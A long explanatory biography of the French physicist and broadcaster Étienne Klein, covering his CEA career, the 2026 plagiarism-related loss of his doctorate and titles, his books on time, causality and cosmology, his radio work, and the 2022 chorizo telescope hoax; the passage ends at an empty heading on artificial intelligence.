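# Étienne Klein: physicist, writer on time and science broadcaster

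## Who is Étienne Klein, and how did he build his career in French physics?

Étienne Klein, born in 1958, is a French physicist, philosopher of science and popular author. He made his career at the CEA, France's Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission, and presented a weekly science programme on the public radio station France Culture for twelve years. The French press reported that in June 2026 Université Paris Cité revoked his 1999 doctorate in philosophy of science because of plagiarism in the thesis, and that within a month he had also lost the radio programme and his title of research director. Many outdated biographies still list both the doctorate and the title.

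The institutions have confirmed only part of this. franceinfo's *L'université Paris Cité retire le doctorat du physicien Etienne Klein* (2026) reported the revocation of Klein's doctorate on 12 June, a day after the media-criticism site Arrêt sur images broke the news. The university has said only that it has "issued individual decisions against the person concerned" and will not comment further, according to Times Higher Education's *Calls for more transparency after French plagiarism scandal* (2026). A CEA spokesperson told the journal *Science* that Klein no longer holds the title of research director, according to the Chinese science writer 陈 (2026), in *博士论文2/3页面涉抄袭，著名物理学家被撤销学位，学术生涯彻底断送*.

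Klein trained as an engineer at École Centrale Paris, one of the grandes écoles, selective schools separate from the French universities that supply much of the country's technical and managerial elite. In 1982 he took a DEA (diplôme d'études approfondies) in theoretical physics, a one-year postgraduate diploma that usually led to a doctorate. His biographies mention only a doctorate in philosophy, which he took seventeen years later, at 41. He could still work at the CEA without a physics doctorate, because it hires engineers from the grandes écoles as well as researchers with doctorates. The agency began in 1945 with civil and military nuclear energy and grew to run some of the country's largest laboratories for fundamental physics, many of them at Saclay, south-west of Paris.

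### Three technical projects

*Étienne Klein*, a biography from the speakers' agency Minds, lists three projects from Klein's early career: the separation of isotopes by laser, an accelerator with superconducting cavities, and the design of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *27年前的博士论文存在抄袭，明星学者被高校撤销学位* (李 and 王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, lists the same three.

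Laser isotope separation is a way of enriching uranium. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, and most power reactors need fuel in which the share of the lighter isotope, uranium-235, has been raised from 0.7 per cent to between 3 and 5 per cent. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so the usual methods separate them by their small difference in mass. Laser separation relies on the colours of light that their electrons absorb, which differ very slightly because the nuclei differ in mass and size. An engineer can therefore vaporise uranium metal and light it with a laser tuned so finely that only the uranium-235 atoms respond. After a few absorptions, each of these atoms loses an electron and becomes charged, while the uranium-238 stays neutral. An electric field then draws the charged atoms to a collecting plate. The process has to run at high power for long periods,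 next to a bath of molten uranium, without the laser changing colour. France now enriches its uranium with gas centrifuges.

The second project concerned how accelerators push particles, which they do with electric fields inside hollow metal chambers called cavities. The field reverses direction many millions of times a second, and the particles travel in bunches timed to arrive when it points forwards. In a copper cavity, much of the power goes into heating the walls, so many such machines can run only in short pulses. A niobium cavity cooled to a few degrees above absolute zero is superconducting and loses very little power, so it can hold a strong field continuously, although the refrigeration is expensive. Minds describes Klein's involvement as "study", which leaves open whether the machine ever ran.

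陈 gives slightly more detail about his work on the LHC, specifying that it was on beam dynamics, the calculation of how particles move inside the ring. A proton in the LHC covers the 27-kilometre circuit about 11,000 times a second, or some 400 million times in a ten-hour run. Some magnets bend its path and others focus it, and it swings from side to side about the ideal orbit. No magnet is perfect, and each small flaw gives the proton a small kick. If the proton makes a whole number of swings per turn, it meets the same flaw at the same point of its swing every time, and the kicks add up until it hits the wall of the pipe. If the number of swings per turn is a simple fraction, the same can happen over several turns. Before anyone builds the magnets, the designers have to find settings that avoid these resonances and work out how large an error in the magnets the machine can tolerate.

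Klein's own contribution to any of the three is much harder to establish. The accounts describe him as taking part but give no dates, team names or results. A biography on the website of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, is vaguer still and mentions only various large physics projects. His parliamentary biographies list books but no research papers. He may still have published physics, since accelerator design often ends up in internal reports and in conference papers with long author lists, and a one-page note for members of parliament has little room for either. But none of these accounts credits him with a particular result in physics, and his reputation does not seem to have rested on one.

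### Management, the doctorate and the title

Klein moved into management in 1997, serving until 2005 as deputy to the CEA's director for the sciences of matter, according to Puremédias' *Étienne Klein (France Culture) perd son doctorat* (2026). He helped run the division responsible for the agency's fundamental research in physics and chemistry. He had already published his first book, in 1991.

Two years into this job, he defended his thesis on the search for unity in physics at Université Paris-Diderot, a predecessor of Université Paris Cité. Presses universitaires de France published it as a book in 2000. Guémart (2024), in *Étienne Klein, une thèse constellée de plagiats*, an investigation for Arrêt sur images, described the thesis as the base on which Klein built his career and his scientific legitimacy. The chronology only partly supports this, because Klein had joined the CEA, taken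 the deputy's post and won his first national prize for popularising physics before the thesis. His formal standing as a researcher, which a doctorate makes possible in France, came after it.

French research careers include a qualification that most other countries lack, the HDR (habilitation à diriger des recherches), which allows researchers to supervise doctoral research. Candidates normally need a doctorate and usually apply some years into their careers. They submit an account of their research so far and defend it before a jury, much as they would a thesis. The HDR opens the way to senior posts, including research director (directeur de recherche). According to 陈, Klein's doctorate was the foundation for his HDR, which was a condition of his promotion to research director.

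"Director of research" is a grade at the CEA, and a person can hold it without running a laboratory. The title easily misleads readers of English. Times Higher Education called Klein "the director of research" there, as if he had been in charge of its research. Klein did run a laboratory, but that was a separate appointment.

Each step depends on the one before it, so the loss of the doctorate put the others in doubt. Puremédias concluded that Klein may no longer supervise research. On 2 July 2026, about three weeks after reporting the revocation, Arrêt sur images reported that the CEA title had been withdrawn. The CEA has not given its reasons, and its spokesperson declined to go into detail, citing a duty of confidentiality towards employees. The revocation may well have led to the withdrawal, and 陈 treats the events as a chain reaction.

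Sources disagree on when Klein obtained the title of research director. 陈 gives 2006 and Puremédias gives 2009. Two undated biographies were written for OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing scientific and technological choices. The earlier one, which is on the websites of both the Sénat, the upper house, and the Assemblée nationale, includes no book later than 2005. It describes Klein as a physicist, a doctor in philosophy of science and the head of a CEA laboratory, but doesn't mention the title. The later one, which includes a book edition from 2012, gives the title in its first sentence. This fits 2009 better than 2006, but an omission from such a short note is weak evidence.

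### LARSIM

The laboratory was LARSIM, the Laboratoire de recherche sur les sciences de la matière, a small group at Saclay devoted to the philosophy of physics and to science in society. "Sciences de la matière" is the ordinary French expression for physics and chemistry taken together. *Etienne Klein*, Normandie pour la Paix's English biography for a forum at which he spoke, mistranslates it as "Materials Science".

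The profile *Etienne KLEIN*, published by the annual economics conference Les Rencontres Économiques, lists his research interests as the foundations of physics, the interpretation of quantum mechanics, the question of time, and the relations between science and society. The interpretation of quantum mechanics falls between physics and philosophy. The theory predicts the probabilities of measurement results with great accuracy, but physicists still disagree about what it describes, if anything, when nobody is measuring. The relations between science and society also mattered in practice to his employer, whose business includes nuclear power.

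LARSIM worked among experimental physicists. A CEA calendar from around the end of 2009 lists a LARSIM seminar by Richard Healey, a philosopher of physics, alongside a talk on vortices in superconductors and a thesis defence on magnetic sensors. Klein also sat on the scientific committee of *Clefs CEA*, a journal that the CEA sent free to subscribers.

Sources also disagree about when Klein founded the laboratory, LARSIM, and whether he did so alone. Normandie pour la Paix says he founded it in 2007. 陈 also calls him the founder, in the same sentence as his 2006 promotion, so the year could be read as applying to both. Schepman (2026), in *Étienne Klein*, a long article on the plagiarism affair for the French site Bon Pote, calls him a co-founder but names no one else. The earlier parliamentary biography already describes him as LARSIM's director. Its list of books stops at 2005, so it probably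 dates from 2006 or soon after, which fits either year. In either case, the laboratory was founded shortly after he left the deputy's post in 2005, and he was still its head in a profile that Les Rencontres Économiques published in 2024 or later.

It is unclear how much standing the laboratory gave him among philosophers. Stéphanie Ruphy, professor of philosophy of science at the École normale supérieure in Paris, told Times Higher Education in June 2026, at the height of the scandal, that he is neither active in the philosophy of science community nor recognised there as a peer. This is one person's view, but it is consistent with the biographies, which describe his work as books for a wide readership.

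### Teaching, prizes and public posts

While working at the CEA, Klein taught quantum and particle physics for several years at his old school, École Centrale Paris, and later the philosophy of science. The parliamentary biographies describe him as a professor of both subjects. In 2015 the school merged with another engineering school to form CentraleSupélec, where he continued to teach the philosophy of physics.

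Klein has won most of his prizes for his writing and teaching. The Société française de physique gave him its Jean Perrin prize for popularising science in 1997. He won the Grammaticakis-Neumann prize of the Académie des sciences in 2000 and the Jean Rostand prize in 2004. He is an officer of the Palmes académiques, a state order for services to education, and became a knight of the Légion d'honneur in 2010. In 2020, four years after the magazine *L'Express* first published evidence of plagiarism in his books, the Académie des sciences morales et politiques gave him a prize for an essay on physics. 李 and 王 take that award as a sign that the first plagiarism affair had done him little harm.

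Klein's reputation led to appointments to advisory bodies. He joined the Conseil d'analyse de la société, a government advisory council under the philosopher Luc Ferry, and the scientific council of the Cité des sciences, the large science museum in Paris. He also became a member of the Académie des technologies, a national academy that advises on technology and its uses.

The most prominent of these posts was at IHEST, the Institut des hautes études pour la science et la technologie, a public institute that trains senior officials and managers in questions of science and society. Many of them will have to make decisions about fields such as energy or biotechnology without being specialists. As president, Klein chaired the board, while a director ran the institute from day to day. The government appointed him, which showed a measure of official trust in him as a go-between for science and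 the state. ScienceInsider, the news service of *Science*, reported that he seemed likely to lose the presidency, in a passage reproduced by the American site Heavy. He lost it in 2017 after an inquiry into plagiarism commissioned by the research ministry, but kept his job at the CEA. The accounts of his removal give no date for when he became president.

He also kept his seat on the scientific council of OPECST and was still there in April 2026, according to Schepman. The council's outside experts advise the office's members, who come from both houses of parliament and examine matters such as nuclear waste or genetic engineering before their colleagues legislate. In June, Arnaud Saint-Martin, a member of parliament who belongs to OPECST, told Times Higher Education that he had written to ask for Klein's removal. He had received no formal reply by 24 June.

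## What do his books say about time and physics?

Klein has written more about time than about any other subject. *Les Tactiques de Chronos* (2003) examines everyday ideas about time, and *Le facteur temps ne sonne jamais deux fois* (2007) returns to the question of what makes it pass. *Discours sur l'origine de l'univers* (2010) discusses whether physics can describe a beginning, and *Matière à contredire* (2018) is about what philosophers can learn from physics. Earlier, Klein and the physicist Michel Spiro edited the proceedings of a conference on the direction of time, held by the Société française de physique in December 1993. The second edition, *Le temps et sa flèche*, appeared in 1996.

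Klein repeats the same arguments in articles and lectures, sometimes paragraph for paragraph. Most of the physics is other people's work, which he explains for general readers. Investigators have found passages copied from other authors in some of his books, so any given sentence in them may not be his, but the copying doesn't affect whether the physics is right.

### The course of time and the arrow of time

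Klein thinks people use the word "time" for two different things, which physics can separate. *De quoi la flèche du temps est-elle le nom ?*, an undated paper from his years at LARSIM, calls them the course of time and the arrow of time. The course of time is the succession of instants, none of which comes back. The arrow of time is the irreversibility of things that happen in time, such as ageing or the mixing of two liquids. *What Does the “Arrow of Time” Mean?* (Klein, 2016) gives the example of a quick return trip between Paris and London. The traveller has undone the movement but is still slightly older.

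Klein's favourite illustration of the course and arrow of time is the work of the painter Roman Opalka. From 1965 until his death in 2011, Opalka painted the whole numbers in sequence and photographed himself after each session. By July 2004 he had reached 5,486,028. The numbers represent the course of time because each one is new but is made in the same way, by adding one to the last. The photographs show the arrow of time in Opalka's ageing face.

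Klein also compares time to a long room with identical end walls, in which all the chairs face the same way. Only the chairs' direction needs explaining, and the arrow of time is likewise a feature of what time contains rather than of time itself. In the English article, Klein refers readers to the philosopher Huw Price for this contrast between contents and container. In the French paper, he credits an earlier version of the whole distinction to Albert Lautman, a philosopher of mathematics. Klein himself mainly stresses its importance, since he thinks philosophers should adopt the distinction from physics.

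In *Les Tactiques de Chronos*, Klein uses the example of a film of two billiard balls colliding, which looks just as plausible when played backwards, according to a review in *Recensions* (2007), the book pages of a Quebec journal. This is because Newton's second law, F = m d²x/dt², relates force to acceleration, and time appears squared in it, so replacing t with −t leaves the law unchanged. The velocities change sign and the balls retrace their paths, still obeying the same law.

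A common textbook example is a film of an egg breaking on the floor, which looks absurd in reverse even though every molecule still obeys the laws of motion. An egg contains more than 10²⁴ molecules, and far more of their possible arrangements make a mess on the floor than make a whole egg, so almost any way the molecules can move leads towards the mess. Entropy is a constant times the logarithm of W, the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same to the naked eye (S = k ln W). Even with only 100 gas molecules wandering freely round a box, the chance of finding them all in the left half is one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰.

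In *La physique et le temps*, Klein (1999) illustrates irreversibility with a lump of sugar dissolving in coffee. He follows Ludwig Boltzmann, who argued in 1872 that collisions drive a gas towards its most probable state. *Les Tactiques de Chronos* adds Henri Poincaré's theorem that a system obeying deterministic laws eventually returns close to its starting state. For the sugar, this would take longer than the age of the universe, so in practice the lump does not re-form.

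This much is standard, and Piettre, in *La mise en question de l’irréversibilité du temps dans la physique contemporaine*, also stresses that the basic laws have no preferred direction in time. But the statistical reasoning works equally well backwards. Someone who knew only that an egg is whole now would have to conclude that it was probably broken a moment ago. To avoid this, physicists assume that the universe began with extremely low entropy, but they disagree about why it did.

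Besides entropy, Klein lists three proposed sources of the arrow of time: measurement in quantum physics, the decay of particles called neutral kaons, and the expansion of the universe. He argues that none of the four involves the constraints that causality places on the course of time, and he takes this to show that the course and the arrow are separate. The evidence from kaons weakens this argument slightly. In 1964 an experiment showed that kaons break a symmetry called CP, which exchanges particles with antiparticles and left with right. Physicists then assumed a wider symmetry, CPT, which also reverses time, and inferred that kaons distinguish past from future. Klein counts CPT among the consequences of causality, so this evidence for an arrow originally depended on a principle that he assigns to the course.

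The Nobel-winning chemist Ilya Prigogine thought that nature was irreversible even at the microscopic level, and that physics had denied time by leaving irreversibility out of its basic equations. Klein answers with an argument that the mathematician René Thom put to Prigogine in a heated exchange at a symposium Salvador Dalí hosted in 1985. Changing the sign of t in an equation reverses motion, but it doesn't make time itself run backwards. Klein prefers to call the operation "movement reversal".

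Thom's point is sound, but it does not establish that time has a course independent of events. Leibniz held that time is only the order in which events occur. Klein asks whether it would really be meaningless, in a dead universe where nothing moved, to wonder how long nothing had changed. A follower of Leibniz would say yes, because any answer needs a clock, and a clock has to change. Klein partly concedes this, since he uses causality to constrain the course of time but admits that nobody seems able to define causality without mentioning events.

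### Causality and antimatter

According to Klein, physicists now seldom speak of causes, but they have kept a reduced principle of causality, which is that no one can remove an event from the past. In Newtonian physics, this excludes circular time, in which an effect could come round again and interfere with its own cause. In special relativity, it excludes particles that travel faster than light.

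Klein states the relativistic rule in words, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose one observer measures a time Δt and a distance Δx between two events. A second observer, moving at speed v in the direction from the earlier event to the later one, measures the time

Δt' = γ(Δt − vΔx/c²)

where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 0.8c, γ is about 1.67. Take two events one second apart. If they are 200,000 kilometres apart, the moving observer finds an interval of about +0.78 seconds, so their order is the same. If they are 600,000 kilometres apart, the result is about −1.0 seconds, and the order is reversed. Light covers only about 300,000 kilometres in a second, so no signal could have linked the events whose order changed.

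This holds in general. Δt' is negative only if Δx/Δt is greater than c²/v, which is always greater than c because v is less than c. If a signal travelled faster than light, some observers would see it arrive before it left, and with a suitable relay someone could send a message into their own past.

Einstein's 1905 theory already contains all of this, but once gravity is included, causality becomes an extra assumption. In *La mathématisation du temps épuise-t-elle la question du temps ?* (2008), Klein acknowledges that general relativity allows spacetimes in which a particle can loop back into its own past, and says that physicists discard them in the name of causality. Quantum theory may loosen the principle further. In Pour la science's *Temps et quantique* (2026), Hippolyte Dourdent describes how physicists can "play with" causality.

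Klein's most striking use of the principle concerns antimatter. An antiparticle has the same mass as its particle and the opposite charge, and the electron's is the positron. Klein says antiparticles are needed to make quantum theory compatible with relativity and causality. In relativistic quantum calculations, the mathematics for a particle alone includes a small contribution for its travelling from A to B even when light could not make the journey in time. Observers then disagree about whether it was at A or B first, as they do about the events 600,000 kilometres apart. Where one describes a negative charge going from A to B, another describes a positive charge, the antiparticle, going from B to A. The particle and antiparticle contributions cancel exactly at such distances, so nothing done at A can affect a measurement at B.

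Klein's argument linking causality to antimatter is textbook quantum field theory, but his compressed version blurs a step. He says that the operators creating and destroying a particle must commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, when light cannot travel between the points where they act. Strictly, those operators do not commute by themselves. Commutation requires fields that combine the destruction of a particle with the creation of its antiparticle. For electrons, even these fields change sign when their order changes, and only measurable quantities commute. Klein also writes that causality made it possible to predict antimatter, which is doubtful as history. Paul Dirac predicted the positron in 1931 from negative-energy solutions to his equation for the electron, and the argument from causality came afterwards.

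### Does the present exist?

Relativity has no single "now" for the whole universe, since observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Many physicists and philosophers therefore favour a block universe, in which past, present and future events all exist equally in a four-dimensional spacetime and the passage of time is an illusion. The opposing view, presentism, holds that only the present exists. *Discussion du présentisme de Katherine Brading* (2018), a conference abstract, explains that special relativity makes presentism hard to defend. A compromise view holds that the past and present exist but the future does not, so reality keeps growing. An account from the Université de Genève notes that relativity poses problems for this view too.

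Klein presents the arguments that the flow of time is an illusion, that the brain produces it and that it is real, but he doesn't choose between them. He does defend the course of time against physicists who deny it because their equations work in both directions. He says they might as well deny electric charge, because nothing would change if everyone called electrons positive and protons negative. The comparison shows that something real can have an arbitrary direction, but not that anything moves along the line of time.

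In *Qui a autorité pour parler du temps ?* (2017), Klein raised a difficulty for the view that time depends on minds. The universe is at least 13.8 billion years old and humanity only about 2 million, so time must have existed without people for nearly all of its history. He attributes the argument to numerous authors, and the philosopher Quentin Meillassoux had made a version of it well known in 2006. The argument works against the idea that minds create the order of events, but a believer in the block universe can accept it entirely, because the Earth forms before the first humans appear in the block whether or not time flows.

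Klein suspects that something renews the present from one instant to the next, and he calls this unknown mechanism the "engine of time". As he recounts, Henri Bergson had already asked how points lying side by side on a line could produce succession, and the physicist Lee Smolin complains that graphs of motion freeze time. But an engine seems a poor solution, because Klein's own objection to comparing time with a river applies to it too. He rejects that comparison because a river has a speed, while the speed of time could only be one hour per hour. An engine that produces instants one after another would likewise need a time in which to run.

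Klein also leaves open the possibility that time comes from something more basic. Roger Penrose proposed building spacetime out of light rays, since they determine which events can influence which. In what he calls twistor space, each ray becomes a single point, and each event becomes the set of rays passing through it. Many equations are simpler there, but Klein reported in 2008 that nobody knew what a quantum version would look like.

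### The origin of the universe

Galaxies are moving apart, so they were closer together in the past. If physicists run the equations of general relativity backwards, the density of the universe rises until it becomes infinite at a time they label zero. But within about 10⁻⁴³ seconds of that point, they would need a theory combining gravity with quantum physics, and they have no tested one. The instant zero is therefore an extrapolation beyond the range where anyone can trust general relativity. Klein was already making this argument in 1999, and it is why he says the universe is "at least" 13.8 billion years old.

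*Discours sur l'origine de l'univers* challenges claims that physicists and journalists make in public about the origin of the universe. A notice for a library event, CEA's *Rencontre autour des livres* (2013), lists some of them, including the promise that accelerators would soon reveal the origin by making "big bangs" underground. Reeves (1991) had already warned in *Le big-bang* that people were mistaking the theory for an account of creation, and recalled that Pope Pius XII had identified it with the biblical "let there be light". Klein accepts the expansion and the hot, dense early universe, and objects only to treating them as proof of a first instant, though a reviewer in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Un hasard sans grande nécessité* mistakenly credited him with refuting the Big Bang theory.

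Klein also makes a logical argument about the origin of the universe. In *L'univers a-t-il connu un instant zéro ?*, a lecture in Rabat, Klein (2015) began with atoms. The lightest nuclei formed in the universe's first three minutes, ordinary stars made the heavier ones up to iron, and exploding stars made the rest. Explaining the origin of atoms therefore means describing what came before them and how it produced them. Explaining the origin of the universe in the same way would require something before it, and then the universe would not be the true beginning. If there was nothing before it, the explanation would have to show how nothing produced something.

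This assumes that a universe with a finite past must have followed an earlier state of nothing, but it may have had no earlier state. In 1983 James Hartle and Stephen Hawking worked out a model of this kind, in which asking what came before the Big Bang is like asking what lies north of the North Pole. Klein uses the same comparison in *Les Tactiques de Chronos*, according to *Recensions*. There is also more evidence for some kind of beginning than his emphasis suggests. In 2003 Arvind Borde, Alan Guth and Alexander Vilenkin proved that a universe that has been expanding on average throughout its past cannot have been expanding for ever. Their theorem leaves open what preceded the expansion, if anything did, so it does not establish an instant zero either.

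### Locality and Klein's method

Klein describes his philosophical work as looking for "negative philosophical discoveries", results in physics that rule out some answers to a philosophical question without settling it. He has attributed the phrase to two philosophers, Maurice Merleau-Ponty in a preface and Jacques Merleau-Ponty in the transcript of the Rabat lecture. The preface is to a reissue of *À la recherche du réel* (1979), a book on quantum physics and reality by the physicist Bernard d'Espagnat. Klein read it as a student and later wrote another book with d'Espagnat.

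His main example is the dispute between Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr. Einstein thought that physics had to describe things as they are, whether or not anyone measures them. Aslangul (2013) quotes a 1948 passage in which Einstein added that things in different places must exist independently of each other. Bohr thought it impossible to separate a particle's behaviour cleanly from the apparatus that measures it. In 1935 Einstein and two colleagues considered a pair of particles that had interacted and then moved apart. A measurement on one allows a physicist to predict the result for the other. They argued that if the measurement cannot disturb the distant particle, that particle must already have had the predicted property, and quantum theory must be incomplete because it doesn't include that property.

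John Bell found a way to test this in 1964. In the version that experimenters generally use, one of them measures either A or A' on the first particle, and another measures either B or B' on its partner. Every result is +1 or −1. If the particles carry all their answers with them, the sum

AB + AB' + A'B − A'B' = A(B + B') + A'(B − B')

is always +2 or −2, because one of the brackets is zero and the other is ±2. The average over many pairs must then lie between −2 and 2. Quantum theory predicts up to 2√2, about 2.83, and in 1982 Alain Aspect's team measured about 2.70.

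Klein concludes that physicists must give up Einstein's interpretation. In a November 2025 talk reported by Reflets de la physique, he said that the principle of locality had finally given way to quantum physics. This is the majority view, but the experiments allow more interpretations than he suggests. Followers of David Bohm hold that reality is independent of measurement and accept influences at a distance. Supporters of the many-worlds interpretation say that every outcome occurs, and many of them believe that this preserves locality. D'Espagnat was more careful, concluding only that at least one of several apparently obvious assumptions must be false. No one can use entangled pairs to send a message, so the ban on faster-than-light signals still holds.

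Klein's treatment of time is a weaker case of the same method. Bell derived a number from an assumption, and experiments contradicted that number. No experiment has contradicted the idea that time is nothing more than change, and Klein bases his distinction between the two on his reading of the equations. He acknowledges the problem, writing that Newton could have called the variable t a "truc", a thingummy, and that philosophers would then have gone on discussing time without consulting physicists. His conclusions follow only if physical time is more authentic than other kinds, which he assumes.

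Philosophers in the tradition of Edmund Husserl start instead from the present as people live it, including the immediate past still in mind and the near future they expect. Followers of the two approaches ignored each other throughout the twentieth century, according to a 2023 review in La Vie des idées of Francis Wolff's attempt at a third approach. Klein was once closer to a compromise. In 1999 he wrote that there really was more than one kind of time, physical and psychological, and that people had to accept this. By 2017 he was listing "psychological time" among the expressions that confuse time with what happens in it.

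## What did he tell the public about science, truth and AI?

### The radio programmes

Klein's first regular slot on France Culture was *Le Monde selon Étienne Klein* ("The world according to Étienne Klein"), a short column in the breakfast show. 李 and 王 list it alongside his longer weekly programme, *La Conversation scientifique*. The column seems to have begun in 2012, and people who give that year as the start of the weekly programme are probably confusing the two. 陈 dates the weekly programme from 2014 and gives a total of 565 episodes up to 2026, or about 47 a year, which fits a weekly programme with a summer break. The Paris radio station Fréquence protestante said he had been making it for ten years when it announced an interview with him, probably in May 2024.

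On Saturdays Klein talked to a guest, often a researcher, about a question that served as the episode's title. In November 2014 he asked the theoretical physicist Robi Peschanski what theorists are looking for. Peschanski was at the Institut de physique théorique (IPhT) at Saclay, which is part of the CEA, where Klein also worked. According to IPhT's *Robi Peschanski on air on France Culture* (2014), the programme lasted 45 minutes, and Peschanski mixed personal memories with the landmarks of particle physics since the 1960s. When IPhT (2016) announced an October broadcast with another of its physicists, Marc Barthelemy, the programme had grown to an hour.

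Klein's programme later covered subjects well beyond physics. The episodes that Apple Podcasts listed for May 2026 include one on addiction, with a psychiatrist from the Marmottan hospital in Paris, and one on what medicine and literature have in common. Late that month, the philosopher Thomas Souverain discussed the values of AI on the programme. It was still called *La Conversation scientifique* that May, although it is sometimes said to have become *Science en question*. It had the same name in June, when France Culture decided not to renew it, according to Satellifacts' *« La Conversation scientifique » d’Etienne Klein n’est pas reconduite après l'affaire de plagiat* (2026).

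The size of the audience is harder to establish. The programme ranked second among science podcasts in an undated Apple Podcasts chart for France, behind *La Science, CQFD*, also from France Culture. The chart doesn't give listener numbers or include people who heard the Saturday broadcast.

### Settled science and open research

In *La science dit-elle « LE VRAI » ?* (2006), Klein took a position between two extremes. The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers active between the world wars, held that only scientific statements describe the world and that metaphysics expresses feelings, much as poetry does. At the other extreme, some sociologists of science treat theories as conventions that researchers agree on among themselves. Klein quotes one of them, Steven Shapin, as saying that people, not reality, are the source of what they know.

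Klein grants that outside interests steer research. Military needs helped nuclear physics grow, and medical needs did the same for magnetic resonance. But he argues that if such interests also determined the content of physics, someone should be able to show how the content of nuclear physics reflects a military interest, and nobody has.

His main example is Einstein, who was a patent examiner in Bern when he worked out special relativity. Klein says that patents for synchronising clocks played a decisive part in the theory, and so in the formula E = mc². But physicists have since applied the formula successfully in situations Einstein never foresaw, and Klein concludes that it has become a law of nature, independent of its origins. The patent story is less certain than he suggests, because Peter Galison, the historian who argued for it in 2003, relied largely on circumstantial evidence.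 Klein's argument doesn't depend on the story, since he is using it to concede a point to the other side.

He also concedes that scientists are as prejudiced as anyone else and seldom point out the weaknesses of their own theories. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks that objectivity comes from their criticism of one another. A consensus reached this way shows what most of a field accepts as possibly true at that moment, but it does not prove a theory.

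Klein adds that scientists were right to choose the hypothesis that the Earth turns because it does turn, and that their decision isn't what makes it turn. A sociologist could agree and still object that the Earth's motion doesn't explain by itself how Galileo's side won. It explains why that side was right, but people on both sides thought the facts supported them.

Klein was just as sceptical of grand claims for science and technology. He did not believe physicists would ever reach a theory of everything, and he was wary of "techno-prophets" who promised that joining bodies to machines would defeat death.

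Klein returned to the subject of truth during the pandemic with *Le Goût du vrai* ("The taste for truth"), which Gallimard published in 2020 in its Tracts series of pamphlets. The title comes from Nietzsche, who predicted that people would lose the taste for truth as it gave them less pleasure. Klein also draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who observed that people now insist on not being fooled but doubt that there is any truth to find.

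His favourite example from the pandemic was a poll that the newspaper *Le Parisien* reported in April 2020, on whether the malaria drug chloroquine worked against Covid-19. Donald Trump and a controversial French doctor were promoting it at the time. In a later interview with The Connexion, *‘Stupidity and provocation are trendier than well-articulated thought’*, Klein said he was shocked that two-thirds of those polled thought it effective. The polling company, Ifop, found 59 per cent, but its other results support his point better. Another 20 per cent said that the drug did not work, and only 21 per cent said they didn't know. No large trial had reported yet, so about four people in five had answered a question that doctors could not. Those who said no were also guessing, though they turned out to be right in June, when a large British trial found that the closely related hydroxychloroquine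 did not reduce deaths among hospital patients.

Klein calls this "ultracrepidarianism", speaking confidently about things one knows nothing about. The word goes back to Pliny's story of a cobbler who rightly criticised a sandal in a painting. When he went on to criticise the leg, the painter told him to stick to sandals. In *Le Goût du vrai* Klein attributes the habit to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at something not to notice, because judging a performance takes much the same skill as giving one. In the original experiments, from 1999, students in the bottom quarter scored on average at about the 12th percentile but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Part of that gap is a statistical artefact, since people at the bottom have little room to underestimate themselves. The effect also doesn't obviously explain the chloroquine poll, since people may have answered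 simply because they were asked and answering was easy.

His remedy was for scientists to distinguish science from research. He used "science" to mean the answers that have stood up to testing, and "research" to mean the work on questions that nobody can answer yet. Doubt belongs mainly to research. He told The Connexion that scientists should state both what they know and what they are still asking, and that people had confused the two during the pandemic. *La vulgarisation scientifique est-elle un échec ?* (Klein, 2021) asks whether popular science has failed. In the foreword, the philosopher André Comte-Sponville wrote that voting cannot settle what is true.

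Klein's distinction is useful, but it is hardest to draw when people need it most. In March 2020 the World Health Organization stated as fact that Covid-19 was not airborne, but later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. Its officials could have made this mistake even if they knew the distinction, because they thought the question was settled.

Klein did not think the French had turned against science itself. In June 2022 he told Edouard Gaudot of the *Green European Journal* that trust in science had stayed at 90 per cent through the pandemic, though he warned it wasn't clear what the figure referred to. He told *The Connexion* that trust in *scientists* had fallen sharply in France, and only there. Both could be true if people still trusted science but had tired of experts arguing on television. He also doubted a poll in which 17 per cent of the French said the Earth was flat,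 because he hardly ever met anyone who believed it.

### The slice of chorizo

On 31 July 2022, less than three weeks after NASA released the first images from the James Webb Space Telescope, Klein posted on Twitter a photo of a slice of chorizo against a black background. He presented it as the telescope's picture of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, and admired the level of detail.

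The telescope could not have taken such a picture. Proxima Centauri is about 4.2 light years away and much smaller than the Sun, so its disc is about a thousandth of an arcsecond across. The smallest detail the telescope can show is dozens of times larger, so the star appears as a point in its images. An astronomer would know this, but most of Klein's followers had no reason to.

The post drew 21,000 likes and nearly 7,000 retweets, and media in more than 60 countries covered it, according to The Connexion. In a related tweet, Klein wrote that, according to contemporary cosmology, Spanish charcuterie exists only on Earth. He urged people to be wary of arguments from authority and of pictures that seem to need no explanation. A few days later he apologised to anyone the hoax had shocked and said it was not original.

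Some critics said he had spread misinformation. According to Klein, CNN called the post fake news, and American sociologists wrote to the CEA to demand his resignation, saying he was damaging the credibility of science. He replied that a prank differs from fake news because it can teach people how to spot fake news.

He told The Connexion that he had wanted to use his scientific authority to fool people, so that they would learn to check the source no matter who published it. He also said that the picture obviously looked like chorizo and that he had thought the joke would be clear. These explanations do not fit together well, because an obvious joke could hardly test whether people check their sources. If the joke worked because of his authority, he was fooling people who had trusted a physicist about a star, which is normally sensible. By the account of science he gave in 2006, specialists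 keep one another honest through criticism. Outsiders cannot join in most of that criticism, so they have to take a good deal on trust.

Klein noticed that the chorizo got more reactions than the genuine telescope pictures he had shared earlier. This fits a large 2018 study of Twitter, in which Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral found that people were about 70 per cent more likely to retweet false news than true news.

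The cosmologist Peter Coles, who blogs as telescoper, recalled in *What's the French for Schadenfreude?* (2026) that he had posted the same joke with the same picture the day before Klein. His post got more than 5,000 likes, and he says most people saw the joke at once. Klein had many times more followers and added a longer caption. On 3 August 2022 Coles wrote that a credit would have been courteous, but that he wasn't really bothered. He had not made the picture, could not remember where he had found it, and said the joke was not new.

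Three days later he was more critical, because readers had written to him about earlier accusations of plagiarism against Klein. His account shows that he made the joke a day before Klein, but not that Klein took it from him. The picture was already circulating, and Klein told The Connexion that chorizo is a common prank among scientists.

### Artificial intelligence

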